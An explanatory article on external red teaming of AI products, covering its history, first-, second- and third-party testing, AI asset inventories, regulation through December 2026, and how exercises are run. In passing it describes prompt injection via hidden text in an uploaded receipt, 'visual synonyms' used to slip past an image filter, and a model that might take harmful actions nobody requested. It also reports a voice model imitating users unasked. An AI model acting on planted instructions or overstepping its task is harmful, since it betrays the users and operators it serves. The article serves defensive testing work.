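# External red teaming of AI products: why outside reviewers are used, and how expertise from several companies and AI asset inventories support it

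## What are external AI red teaming and AI asset inventories?

Red teaming is a structured attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, so that the people responsible for it can fix the flaw. In external red teaming, the testers do not work for the organisation whose system they attack. The companies that train large AI models use the practice, and smaller companies that build products on those models can hire specialist firms to do it. An AI asset inventory is a maintained record of the AI that an organisation has. It supports red teaming because a red team tests only the systems it is assigned, and an organisation with dozens of AI tools cannot choose which to assign without a list.

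The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in AI. The testers often work under controlled conditions and together with the system's developers. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, used the same wording and listed examples of flaws. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes that list, which includes discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse. By this definition, a chatbot that misinforms an honest customer has a flaw even though no one attacked it.

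### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from war games, though accounts differ on which ones. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) attributes the term to the US military and the colour to the Soviet Union. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was formally applying "red team" to its models of the Soviet side as early as the 1960s. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran such simulations for the US government, with a blue team playing the United States.

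The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s. The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems and report the weaknesses that needed repair. In the 1990s, companies and agencies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the exercises expanded after the attacks of September 2001, and testers also tried to get into buildings and trick staff.

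*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was an early proposal to extend red teaming to AI, and Microsoft set up its AI Red Team the same year. OpenAI has brought in outside testers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. At that time, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in security. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the following year more than 2,000 volunteers attacked large language models (programs trained on text to produce text) at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

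The meaning of red teaming changed when the practice moved from security to AI. A security red team tries to gain access or steal something, while an AI red team may only be trying to make the model produce a sentence it shouldn't, so AI red teaming covers a much wider range of harms. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice also lost something, because red teams originally challenged plans before anyone carried them out, whereas AI companies mostly test systems they have already built.

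### Red teaming and its neighbours

Several other kinds of test are similar to red teaming. A hypothetical airline chatbot that answers questions about refunds, looks up bookings and issues vouchers helps show how they differ. Gillespie and colleagues cite a real case in which Air Canada became liable in 2024 for an incorrect claim by its support chatbot.

| Method | What it looks like for the airline's chatbot |
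| --- | --- |
| Benchmark evaluation | Staff put the same 400 refund questions to every new version and count the correct answers. |
| Audit | An assessor takes the airline's written rule that replies must match the current fare conditions, and checks a sample of past chats against it. |
| Penetration test | Security testers try to get from the chat window into the booking database. |
| Bug bounty | The airline offers a reward to anyone who shows how to read another passenger's booking. |
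| Red teaming | Testers play a fraudster, a confused pensioner or a bored teenager, and try whatever might produce an unearned voucher or a false promise. |

A benchmark has fixed questions and a fixed scoring rule, so it can be used to compare two versions of a product, but it measures only failures somebody has already thought of. Ahmad and colleagues find outside human testers most useful where no reliable benchmark exists yet, for instance when a model gains a new form of input or a new tool. The testers' findings can then become a benchmark. In the airline's case, a trick that worked once in a red-team session would be added to the existing benchmark as question 401.

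Audits also need a standard set in advance. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as comparing a product's behaviour with clearly stated expectations, so an auditor may have nothing to report about a harm that the standard leaves out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" more broadly, for outside assessment of safety and security practices at whole AI companies.

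Penetration testing is the practice most similar to red teaming. NIST's entry *penetration testing* collects several definitions, most of which have assessors trying to get around a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. NIST's entry *red team exercise* describes a broader target, with testers simulating an adversary who wants to compromise the organisation's missions or business processes. A red teamer at the airline could therefore succeed by getting the chatbot to issue a thousand vouchers, without breaching the database as a penetration tester would have to.

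In a bug bounty, an organisation publishes a scope and a reward and lets anyone take part instead of choosing the testers, though some AI companies restrict their programmes to people they invite. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI*, a paper on how people report faults in AI systems, that many AI bounties pay for traditional security holes but leave out bias, misinformation and other problems with content. Someone who finds a false refund promise might therefore earn nothing.

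These boundaries are not firm. Ahmad and colleagues count public bounties and challenges as one venue for red teaming, and Gillespie and colleagues describe the whole boundary as unsettled. Readers therefore learn little from the label "red-teamed" alone. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* proposes questions whose answers would make the label more informative, including what exactly the team tested, which threat it had in mind and what would have counted as success.

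### First, second and third parties

External testers can have very different relationships with the company whose product they test. Longpre and colleagues place evaluations on a spectrum of independence. First-party testers work in-house, second-party testers work under contract, and third-party testers are independent. At the airline, the first party is its own staff, the second is a security firm it pays, and a third might be a university researcher who tests the chatbot through its public chat window.

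Others number the parties differently, which causes confusion. In the older auditing convention that Raji and colleagues set out, the second party is a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency checking a facial recognition product that it is buying. A third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit, and it may well be paid by the audited company. Their example is Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. Longpre and colleagues' scheme would class that as second-party work. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI lists even the red teaming that OpenAI itself solicits as a form of third-party evaluation.

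The numbering by contract is more useful for AI products, because it is through the contract that testers lose independence. A hired tester is external in the plain sense that she has no share in the product's launch and may know things that nobody on the staff knows. But the company chose her, pays her, and can decide against hiring her again. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the resulting temptation to soften findings, and adds that the close relationships evaluators may form with a developer's staff are a second source of it. The company also controls what she can examine. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. The company may also control what she can publish. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a maker of hiring software, which hired the consultancy ORCAA as an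 auditor and managed the process through which ORCAA's work reached the public.

Raji and colleagues conclude from this that anyone with a contract counts as *internal* oversight. That seems too strict for finding flaws, since a flaw is just as real whether a contractor or someone without a contract demonstrates it, but about right for judging how much reassurance to take from a contractor's report that all is well.

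Embedded evaluators, a newer arrangement, don't fit neatly into any of the categories. They are outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting such evaluators in September 2026. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the independence of these evaluations.

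### Models, systems and agents

A description of a red teaming exercise should cover who does the testing and what they test. Loose language causes the most confusion about what is being tested. An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. Ahmad and colleagues define an AI system as one or more models combined with other components such as data inputs, software and interfaces. A product is a system offered to users. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions over many steps to reach a goal.

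The airline's chatbot contains all of these. Its model is a large language model that the airline rents from a developer. The airline has added written instructions on tone and limits, a folder of fare rules from which software copies relevant passages into each conversation, a connection to the booking database, a filter on the replies, and the chat window. Together with the model, these parts make up a system. Once the chatbot can cancel a flight, find another one and issue a voucher for the difference to fulfil one customer's request, it is also an agent.

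A red team that tests only the model will learn whether it can produce insults or write a fraudulent email, but will miss problems in the rest of the product. For example, the folder still holds last year's refund rules, so even a flawless model would quote the wrong ones, and the booking connection returns any passenger's record to anyone who types a valid reference code. The team would also miss an uploaded receipt with a line of hidden text telling the model to issue a voucher. This is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. The receipt attack depends on both the model and the voucher tool, and neither would look broken if tested separately.

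A secure system can contain insecure parts if proper controls surround them. For example, a model that will promise anything to anyone does limited damage if the tool it uses to issue vouchers has a low cap and a human approves exceptions. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) make this point in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* and also note that individually safe components can combine into a vulnerable system.

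Sinha and colleagues also present evidence that the AI components and ordinary software in such a system tend to be tested separately. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about computer-security red teams. None of the security papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none of them reported scanning the target or exploiting its ordinary software. The review covers only published papers, so commercial teams may test both parts together more often. The main argument in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* for merging the two kinds of team is that a real attacker will exploit the weakest part of a system, whether that is the AI or the ordinary software.

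Some people oppose the merger because they think AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own bounties and its own centres for handling reports. The weakest-link argument is a good reply where there is an attacker, but it applies less well when a passenger asks an honest question and gets last year's refund rules. To catch that sort of failure, Majumdar and colleagues want broader red teaming than either side proposes. They would test the model and also red team the system across its whole life, from the first proposal to retirement. At the proposal stage, the red team would ask whether the airline needs a chatbot at all.

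### AI assets and the inventory

An AI asset is anything an organisation must know about to secure its AI, including models, systems, agents, prompts, datasets, tools and connections. The airline's rented model, its written instructions, the fare folder, the booking connection and the voucher tool are separate assets because each can change or fail without the others. A model's name is rarely enough to identify an asset. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user accessed it. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products.

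An AI asset inventory is a maintained record of those assets, with their owners, versions, uses and risks. If the developer replaces the rented model in March, a red-team report from January describes a chatbot that the airline no longer runs, and only an up-to-date record will show the mismatch. The inventory also helps red teams prepare. Sinha and colleagues advise them to estimate, before an engagement, what each AI asset is worth to the organisation and how likely an attacker is to exploit it, and they can't do that for unlisted assets. AI that is in use but missing from the record is called unregistered AI or, more commonly, "shadow AI".

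### Two senses of "cross-company"

The "cross-company" expertise recommended for this work can mean people from different parts of a single company. For example, Ray describes how Microsoft formed its AI Red Team in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a Microsoft article from July 2024. The team began with cybersecurity experts, while a separate group, with researchers from around the company, was studying whether generative AI could harm society. The two groups began working together and added a linguist, a neuroscientist and a national security specialist, among others.

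The other sense is people from different companies. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including competitors such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as universities and public bodies. Only this second kind brings in outsiders. Microsoft's linguist may see things that its security engineers miss, but they all work for Microsoft, so their joint work is still first-party testing.

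## Why do companies invite outsiders to test their AI products?

A company like Microsoft can assemble a varied team from its own staff, so it needs another reason to invite outsiders to test its products. Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons from OpenAI's experience: outsiders discover new risks, test whether safeguards hold, bring specialist knowledge, and provide an assessment independent of the company's interests. OpenAI has an interest in making its own practice look worthwhile, but the list is a good starting point because the four goals call for different kinds of tester. A paid contractor can meet the first three, which only require thinking differently from the staff or knowing something they don't. An independent assessment requires someone with little to gain from a good result.

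### Finding risks that nobody listed

OpenAI's GPT-4o model can hold a spoken conversation in a preset voice. Red teamers found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked, which would be useful to fraudsters and unsettling to ordinary users. OpenAI used the testers' data to build safeguards and an automated test that detects when the model departs from its preset voice. A list of risks for text chatbots would not have included voice imitation, because text chatbots don't produce speech.

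Ahmad and colleagues give another example from GPT-4. Red teamers found that the model could convert text to and from Base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. This prompted OpenAI to study whether GPT-4 could encrypt or compress a text so that another model could recover it.

Staff can miss such things partly because they know what the product is for. At the hypothetical airline, the people who built the chatbot will test it with questions about "fare conditions", the term in the rules folder, but a passenger will ask whether she can have her money back because her father has died. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, argue that developers of the most capable AI have to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. They also report that most organisations don't systematically list the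 ways people might misuse their systems.

Colleagues also share assumptions. If everyone in the design meetings assumed that somebody updates the rules folder, nobody will write a test for last year's rules. Someone who has never worked at the airline has not yet learned which questions its staff consider settled. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, connect these shared assumptions to older research on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, which examined the role of normal routine. Red teams in the military and in computer security also treat routine as a possible source of failure, and they use outsiders and contrarians to question it.

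Deadlines and incentives make this worse. An engineer who finds a serious fault a week before launch delays her own team. Even if she hides nothing, she may stop testing when the checklist is complete, or decide that one strange answer was a fluke.

One objection to using outsiders is that they start out knowing little about the product, so they may spend much of their time rediscovering known faults or reporting behaviour that the company intended. Ahmad and colleagues partly accept this. They suggest using an internal red team early on to supply first observations and advise on where outsiders should look. They also note that internal staff usually make the first decisions about which areas to test, because they know how the company developed the model and have seen the earlier results.

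That creates a problem for the argument, because outsiders who take instructions from insiders may inherit the insiders' blind spots. Ahmad and colleagues reply that outside experts help to broaden the list once they begin, and that OpenAI often gives them open-ended instructions when it is looking for new risks. This seems right, but it means the benefit depends on the instructions. If the airline asks an outside firm to try 200 variations on a refund request, it gets extra labour but very few new ideas.

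Outsiders may also arrive too late to change much. Singh and colleagues, who observed three public red-teaming events and interviewed 26 people, complain that such events begin only once the system is built. Majumdar and colleagues make much the same complaint about AI red teaming in general.

### Trying to break the safeguards

The second goal in OpenAI's list is to stress-test safeguards, which include a model's training to refuse certain requests and the filters around the model. Outsiders who tested the image generator DALL-E used "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content but have a different name, to get past its defences against sexually explicit pictures. OpenAI strengthened the defences before it released the system.

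A fresh tester helps because the person who wrote a filter will test it with the requests they already had in mind. If they never thought of visual synonyms, both the filter and the test will miss them. A second person on the same team helps somewhat, but colleagues tend to read the same incident reports and talk about the same tricks. The people who attack the product after launch won't share that background, so a varied group of outsiders resembles them more closely.

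Outsiders can show that a safeguard fails but have no comparable way to show that it works, which weakens this argument. If ten testers find three ways around a filter and the developer closes all three, an eleventh tester might find a fourth. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, negotiated with AI companies in 2023, acknowledge that weaknesses may remain "even after robust red-teaming", so the companies also promised bounties, contests or prizes for people who report flaws later.

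Instead of relying on outsiders for new attacks, a company can have one AI model generate them against another. This costs much less per attempt, and Ahmad and colleagues expect it to take over some of the work so that people can concentrate where they add most. OpenAI already combines the two methods. For DALL-E 3, human testers found gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI then used GPT-4 to produce many more prompts like theirs, and built automated tests from the enlarged set. The case for human outsiders would weaken if models became as good as people at thinking of new kinds of attack, and Ahmad and colleagues say that automated methods are improving.

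However, they also write in their paper that as models become harder to trick, each successful attack takes more effort, so a casual volunteer finds less. A company that wants its safeguards tested properly then needs people with more skill and time.

### Specialist and regional knowledge

Some AI answers are dangerous or wrong in ways that only a specialist can recognise. OpenAI asked scientists to judge how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments and how they handled laboratory safety. A reviewer without scientific training might raise the alarm over a protocol that sounds frightening but would never work, or approve one that looks routine but omits a necessary safety step.

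Law, medicine and regional politics raise the same difficulty. Suppose the airline's chatbot tells a passenger in Madrid that a four-hour delay entitles him to a meal voucher. The reply is polite and matches the airline's own rules, so the staff mark it as correct. A lawyer who knows European passenger rights would ask whether the airline also owes him several hundred euros. The support team could read the same conversation, but they didn't know enough about the law to notice the fault.

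Ahmad and colleagues expect the need for outside experts to grow. As models reason better about difficult subjects, testers need to know more to judge how risky an answer is. A general tester could spot most of an early chatbot's errors, but it takes a biochemist to find a subtle mistake in a plausible answer about biochemistry.

It makes more sense for a company to bring in most specialists, such as biochemists, for a few weeks than to hire them. Hardly any company can permanently employ an expert on every subject its users will raise, from toxicology to Nigerian election law, and a specialist who joins the staff will gradually pick up her colleagues' assumptions. For subjects that come up constantly, though, a company should probably have its own experts, as the largest companies do.

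Using outside specialists also has drawbacks. Many of the people who know enough to judge a new model are researchers or founders who could also profit from it. Ahmad and colleagues warn that early access may give them an unfair lead in their research or business. The company also chooses which specialists to invite, and may not know which ones it needs. For example, the airline won't think to call the lawyer if nobody there suspects that its refund rules conflict with European law.

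### A judgement that doesn't depend on the company

Suppose the airline's product manager, whose bonus depends on the launch, reports that the chatbot is ready. She may be honest, but a passenger or a regulator who reads her report has no way to check that, and knows that a less honest manager would have written the same thing about an unsafe chatbot, so they learn very little from it. They would learn more from a report by someone who would have lost nothing by writing the opposite, even if that person ran the same tests.

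Ahmad and colleagues argue that independent experts strengthen trust in test results by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". Even a company with scrupulous testers might want outsiders to reduce perceived conflicts, because the public cannot see whether the company's own testers are scrupulous.

A hired outsider also has something to lose, namely the next contract. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. In the same article, Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, argues that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Independence depends largely on payment and access, so it is the least secure of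 OpenAI's four reasons.

### Reputation, customers and liability

Companies also invite outside testers out of self-interest, and they partly acknowledge this. In the 2023 commitments, the companies accept that robust red teaming is essential for building successful products and for public confidence in AI, and they list these reasons before threats to national security. Ahmad and colleagues likewise count public trust and the legitimacy of risk assessments among the benefits.

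Business customers can also push companies to hire outside testers. A bank that buys a chatbot usually can't inspect how the vendor trained it, so it has good reason to ask for an outside report before it signs. The vendor then pays for a red team to win the sale. This motive probably matters more to ordinary software companies than worries about catastrophic misuse do, and it encourages reports that are short, recent and reassuring.

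Liability gives companies a reason to commission outside tests and a reason to limit them. If a passenger sues over a false refund promise, the airline can use an outside test to show that it took reasonable care. But if the test report described that fault two months before the passenger's conversation and nobody repaired it, the passenger's lawyer can use the report to show that the airline knew about the problem. A cautious legal department may therefore approve of testing in general while trying to keep the scope narrow and the findings confidential.

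Testing is still useful when a company does it to protect its reputation, because it can lead the company to fix flaws. But the company's motives influence which flaws testers look for. A company worried about headlines will want them to look for insults and scandalous pictures, and may care less about a less visible error that costs each customer 40 euros.

### Is it for show?

Critics go further and suspect that some red teaming is "security theatre", a display that reassures people without making them much safer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* is subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" Ahmad and colleagues cite that paper and concede that red teaming is no panacea. They defend it mainly by pointing to its results. OpenAI repaired the DALL-E filter before release, turned testers' prompts into repeatable tests for later models, and described the red teaming in published system cards,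 the documents developers issue with a model to describe its tests and known risks.

These answers are good for the cases they describe, but they leave open what happens when testers find a problem the company can't easily fix. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming needs to be paired with thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the risks testers discover. Without those, a developer can still release a product after a red team reports alarming results.

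Critics could cite a case that NPR describes, in which SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. OpenAI and SecureBio had agreed on five business days for the evaluation, but SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its work. Independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to a voluntary standard for evaluators. SecureBio ran real tests and disclosed the conditions, but a reader who learned only that outside biologists had evaluated Astra would have overestimated how thorough the evaluation was.

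Singh and colleagues are suspicious for a different reason. They ask whether red teaming protects the public or lets companies use the public as a resource. Volunteers at a public event give a company ideas for improving its product, and the company decides what to do with those ideas. Singh and colleagues still see some value in such events, which teach people how AI models fail, but they object that the volunteers get little say over what counts as a failure.

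A practical way to tell whether outside testing is only for show is to ask what a bad result could have changed. If testers finish two days before a launch that the company has already advertised, their findings can at best affect the next version.

### When companies have promised, or have to

The remaining reason is that a rule or agreement may oblige a company to bring in outsiders. Most of these apply to the few companies that train the most powerful models, so they would not oblige the airline to hire anyone. Some call for outsiders to test the model, while others call only for an audit of whether the company follows its own procedures.

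The 2023 White House commitments are now mainly of historical interest, but they were unusually direct about red teaming. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made them first, and others joined later. The companies promised internal and external red teaming for misuse, risks to society and national security, and agreed to use independent experts for every major public release of a new model within scope. Topics for testing included biological and chemical weapons, hacking, bias, and whether a model could copy itself.

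However, the promise applied only to models more powerful overall than the most advanced one the company had already produced. It did not require outside testing of a smaller, cheaper model, even one released to millions of people. The commitments were also voluntary and set no penalty for breaking them. The companies intended them to last until regulations covered the same issues.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing. Their own staff may do this, so NPR describes the use of outside evaluators under the Act as a recommendation. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to running their own evaluations.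 They may skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search finds no suitable evaluator. Signing is optional, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, and the European Commission can fine those that breach the Act.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 focus more on reviewers than on developers. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers would have had a legal reason to seek it, since it would have given them a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, but any requirement to have an audit would come from other laws. Neither bill, in those forms,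 would require a company to have its product red-teamed.

#### The White House Accord

The US federal government relied on executive orders and pledges through 2026. In June, President Trump signed an order that provides for the government to examine the most advanced models before their public release. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to do this, but after industry objections the signed version gave it 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

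On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the safeguards operate as intended, and a committee of the board receives the reports. Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* that the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

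The accord calls for less testing than the 2023 commitments did. An evaluator might attack the safeguards to see whether they hold, but an auditor could also satisfy the wording by only inspecting records and interviewing staff. The accord names no common auditor and sets no testing method, as Business Standard pointed out in *US AI accord*, and the companies are to work out standards among themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The text leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

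#### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make outside review compulsory. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Its duties would increase with the size of the developer.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Outside review in the bill as introduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None required, but its public report on each new model must state how far it used a third party |
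| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Must explain how it uses a third party to assess dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and must undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the same period, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion | Must also retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

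The yearly audit would check whether a developer follows the safety framework it wrote. A company with an undemanding framework could pass easily, although the bill also requires the Commerce Department to set minimum standards for frameworks. The licensed organisation would have to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which is harder. Under the bill, the model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent reviewers could easily disagree about whether they do.

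Red teaming would most likely fall under the bill's requirement that a third party assess safeguards. Reviewers would probably have to try to get past the safeguards to assess them well, but the bill doesn't prescribe a method. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers such flexibility a strength. He thinks licensed reviewers can keep up with changing practice better than technical standards fixed in a statute.

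Unlike the accord, the bill has real penalties, of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. But it covers only catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. GPT-4o's imitation of a user's voice and almost anything the airline's chatbot might do would presumably fall well short of that.

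Some of the companies that the bill would bind support compulsory review. OpenAI endorsed the plan in September, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic took its own draft to lawmakers in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and let developers pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

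Companies have reasons to support a common rule on outside testing. Under a voluntary system, a developer that gives testers a month may lose ground to a rival that gives them four days, and a common rule removes that disadvantage. Kokotajlo wants legal mandates for a related reason, because evaluators could then insist on terms that they can't win by bargaining. A more self-interested reason is that both the FRONTIER Act as introduced and Anthropic's draft would override certain state laws, so a company that supports them might exchange several sets of rules for one.

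The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the House bill was meant to displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which it describes as closely related statutes on frontier safety. The bill's original text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting.

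#### The position in December 2026

Trahan has since revised her proposal. On 19 November she released an outline that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. The full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

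Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, which improves the prospects of stricter proposals. Senator Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that separates testing from auditing. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, government and independent experts would test advanced systems continuously, and independent auditors would verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release a covered model. Her plan is therefore closer to compulsory external red teaming than the accord or a compliance audit. In the House, Ted Lieu is drafting another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

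At the start of December, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described the states as moving ahead without one. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

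## How is an external red-teaming exercise run?

Neither the White House Accord nor the FRONTIER Act prescribes a testing method, so companies largely follow their own procedures. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) divides an exercise into four steps: the company chooses the testers, decides which versions of the model they may attack, gives them tools and instructions, and turns their results into repeatable tests. It needs a threat model before it starts, and afterwards somebody has to repair the flaws and check the repairs. The company that owns the product makes nearly all of these decisions.

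### Threat model and scope

A threat model describes who or what might cause harm through a system, how, and to whom. When OpenAI's own teams set the first priorities, they consider the abilities they expect a new model to have, problems with earlier models and likely uses. For the airline's chatbot, one entry might be a fraudster who uploads a forged receipt to get vouchers at the airline's expense.

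The threat model also affects which results count as serious. In 2023, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months testing whether Anthropic's models could help someone cause biological harm. *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that such tests begin with experts helping to identify what usually stops a would-be attacker and which tasks would show that a model could remove that obstacle. A single alarming answer proves little, because an attacker would need precise and reliable help with many tasks.

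OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) considers two ways the model, released in September 2026, could lead to serious harm from hacking. A malicious person might use it to attack well-defended systems, or the model might take a harmful action that nobody requested. Testers told only to imitate criminals would look for misuse and would probably never set up the ordinary tasks in which a model might overstep.

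A scope can easily be too narrow. If the airline excludes the booking database because another department owns it, the testers may never report that anyone with a reference code can read a passenger's record.

### Choosing the testers

The company then looks for people whose experience fits the threat model. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized expertise in natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, it put more weight on experience with misleading images and biased portrayals.

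OpenAI's external red teams have grown. It recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals for GPT-4 and more than 100 for GPT-4o. Its testing of GPT-5 in 2025 involved over 400 external testers and more than 9,000 hours of work, according to CyberScoop. That is an average of about 22 hours per tester.

In 2023, OpenAI opened a standing network of testers to rely less on recruiting a new group before each major release. It looked for testers from a range of countries and backgrounds who had expertise in a relevant subject and no conflicts of interest, but it did not require experience with AI. Microsoft instead formed an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities, according to *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026).

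Repeat testers bring experience, but as they get to know a company's policies well, they may also start to share its view of what matters. The four private firms that looked for ways past Astra's safeguards had worked with OpenAI on earlier launches, and had learned its policies and refined their attacks over time. OpenAI told applicants to its network that it would emphasise new perspectives in later exercises, which should help if it does so.

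### Which version do they attack?

Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access, and none of them is best for every purpose.

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawbacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreleased model without safeguards | What the model can do at an early stage, while the results can still guide its training | The model is harder to use and may not show its full abilities. It is less safe than the eventual product, and the company may need extra engineers to make it available. |
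| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether the model's trained refusals hold, and what abilities its later training has added | Testers still can't judge how safe the finished product will be. |
| Unreleased model with safeguards in the model and the surrounding system | Whether filters and other outer defences work too | The company may not yet have switched on its systems for enforcing rules and responding to misuse. |
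| Released product | How all the parts work together, including connected tools and enforcement | Users already have the product, so they may run into a flaw before the testers do. |

Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, its first product to use GPT-4, suggests that testing at more than one stage is useful. More than 20 specialists, mostly Microsoft's own, first explored the raw model. Over 50 then attacked the chatbot in weekly rounds with its safeguards in place. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they started with a list of risks from the raw model but still found new ones in the application.

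A company can also let some users try a product in real work before launch. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Partners doing ordinary work may find failures that a tester trying to break the product would miss.

The airline has fewer options because it rents a finished model, but it can still give testers a copy of the whole chatbot with fictional passenger records and vouchers that can't be redeemed. The copy needs the same fare folder and permissions as the real chatbot, or the testers will be attacking a different system.

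### Instructions, interface and records

Testers need to know how to use the system, which risks the company cares about most and how to report what they find. The interface also affects what they do. Ahmad and colleagues observe that a chat window encourages people to explore, while a form with set tasks produces tidier data. A programming interface lets testers send thousands of attacks, but it doesn't show them what a user would see on a phone.

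The four firms testing Astra had "grey-box" access, meaning they could see some of the system's inner workings. When Astra's safeguards stopped a request, the testers could see which stage had blocked it. An ordinary user sees only a refusal and can't tell whether to disguise the request from a filter or persuade the model itself.

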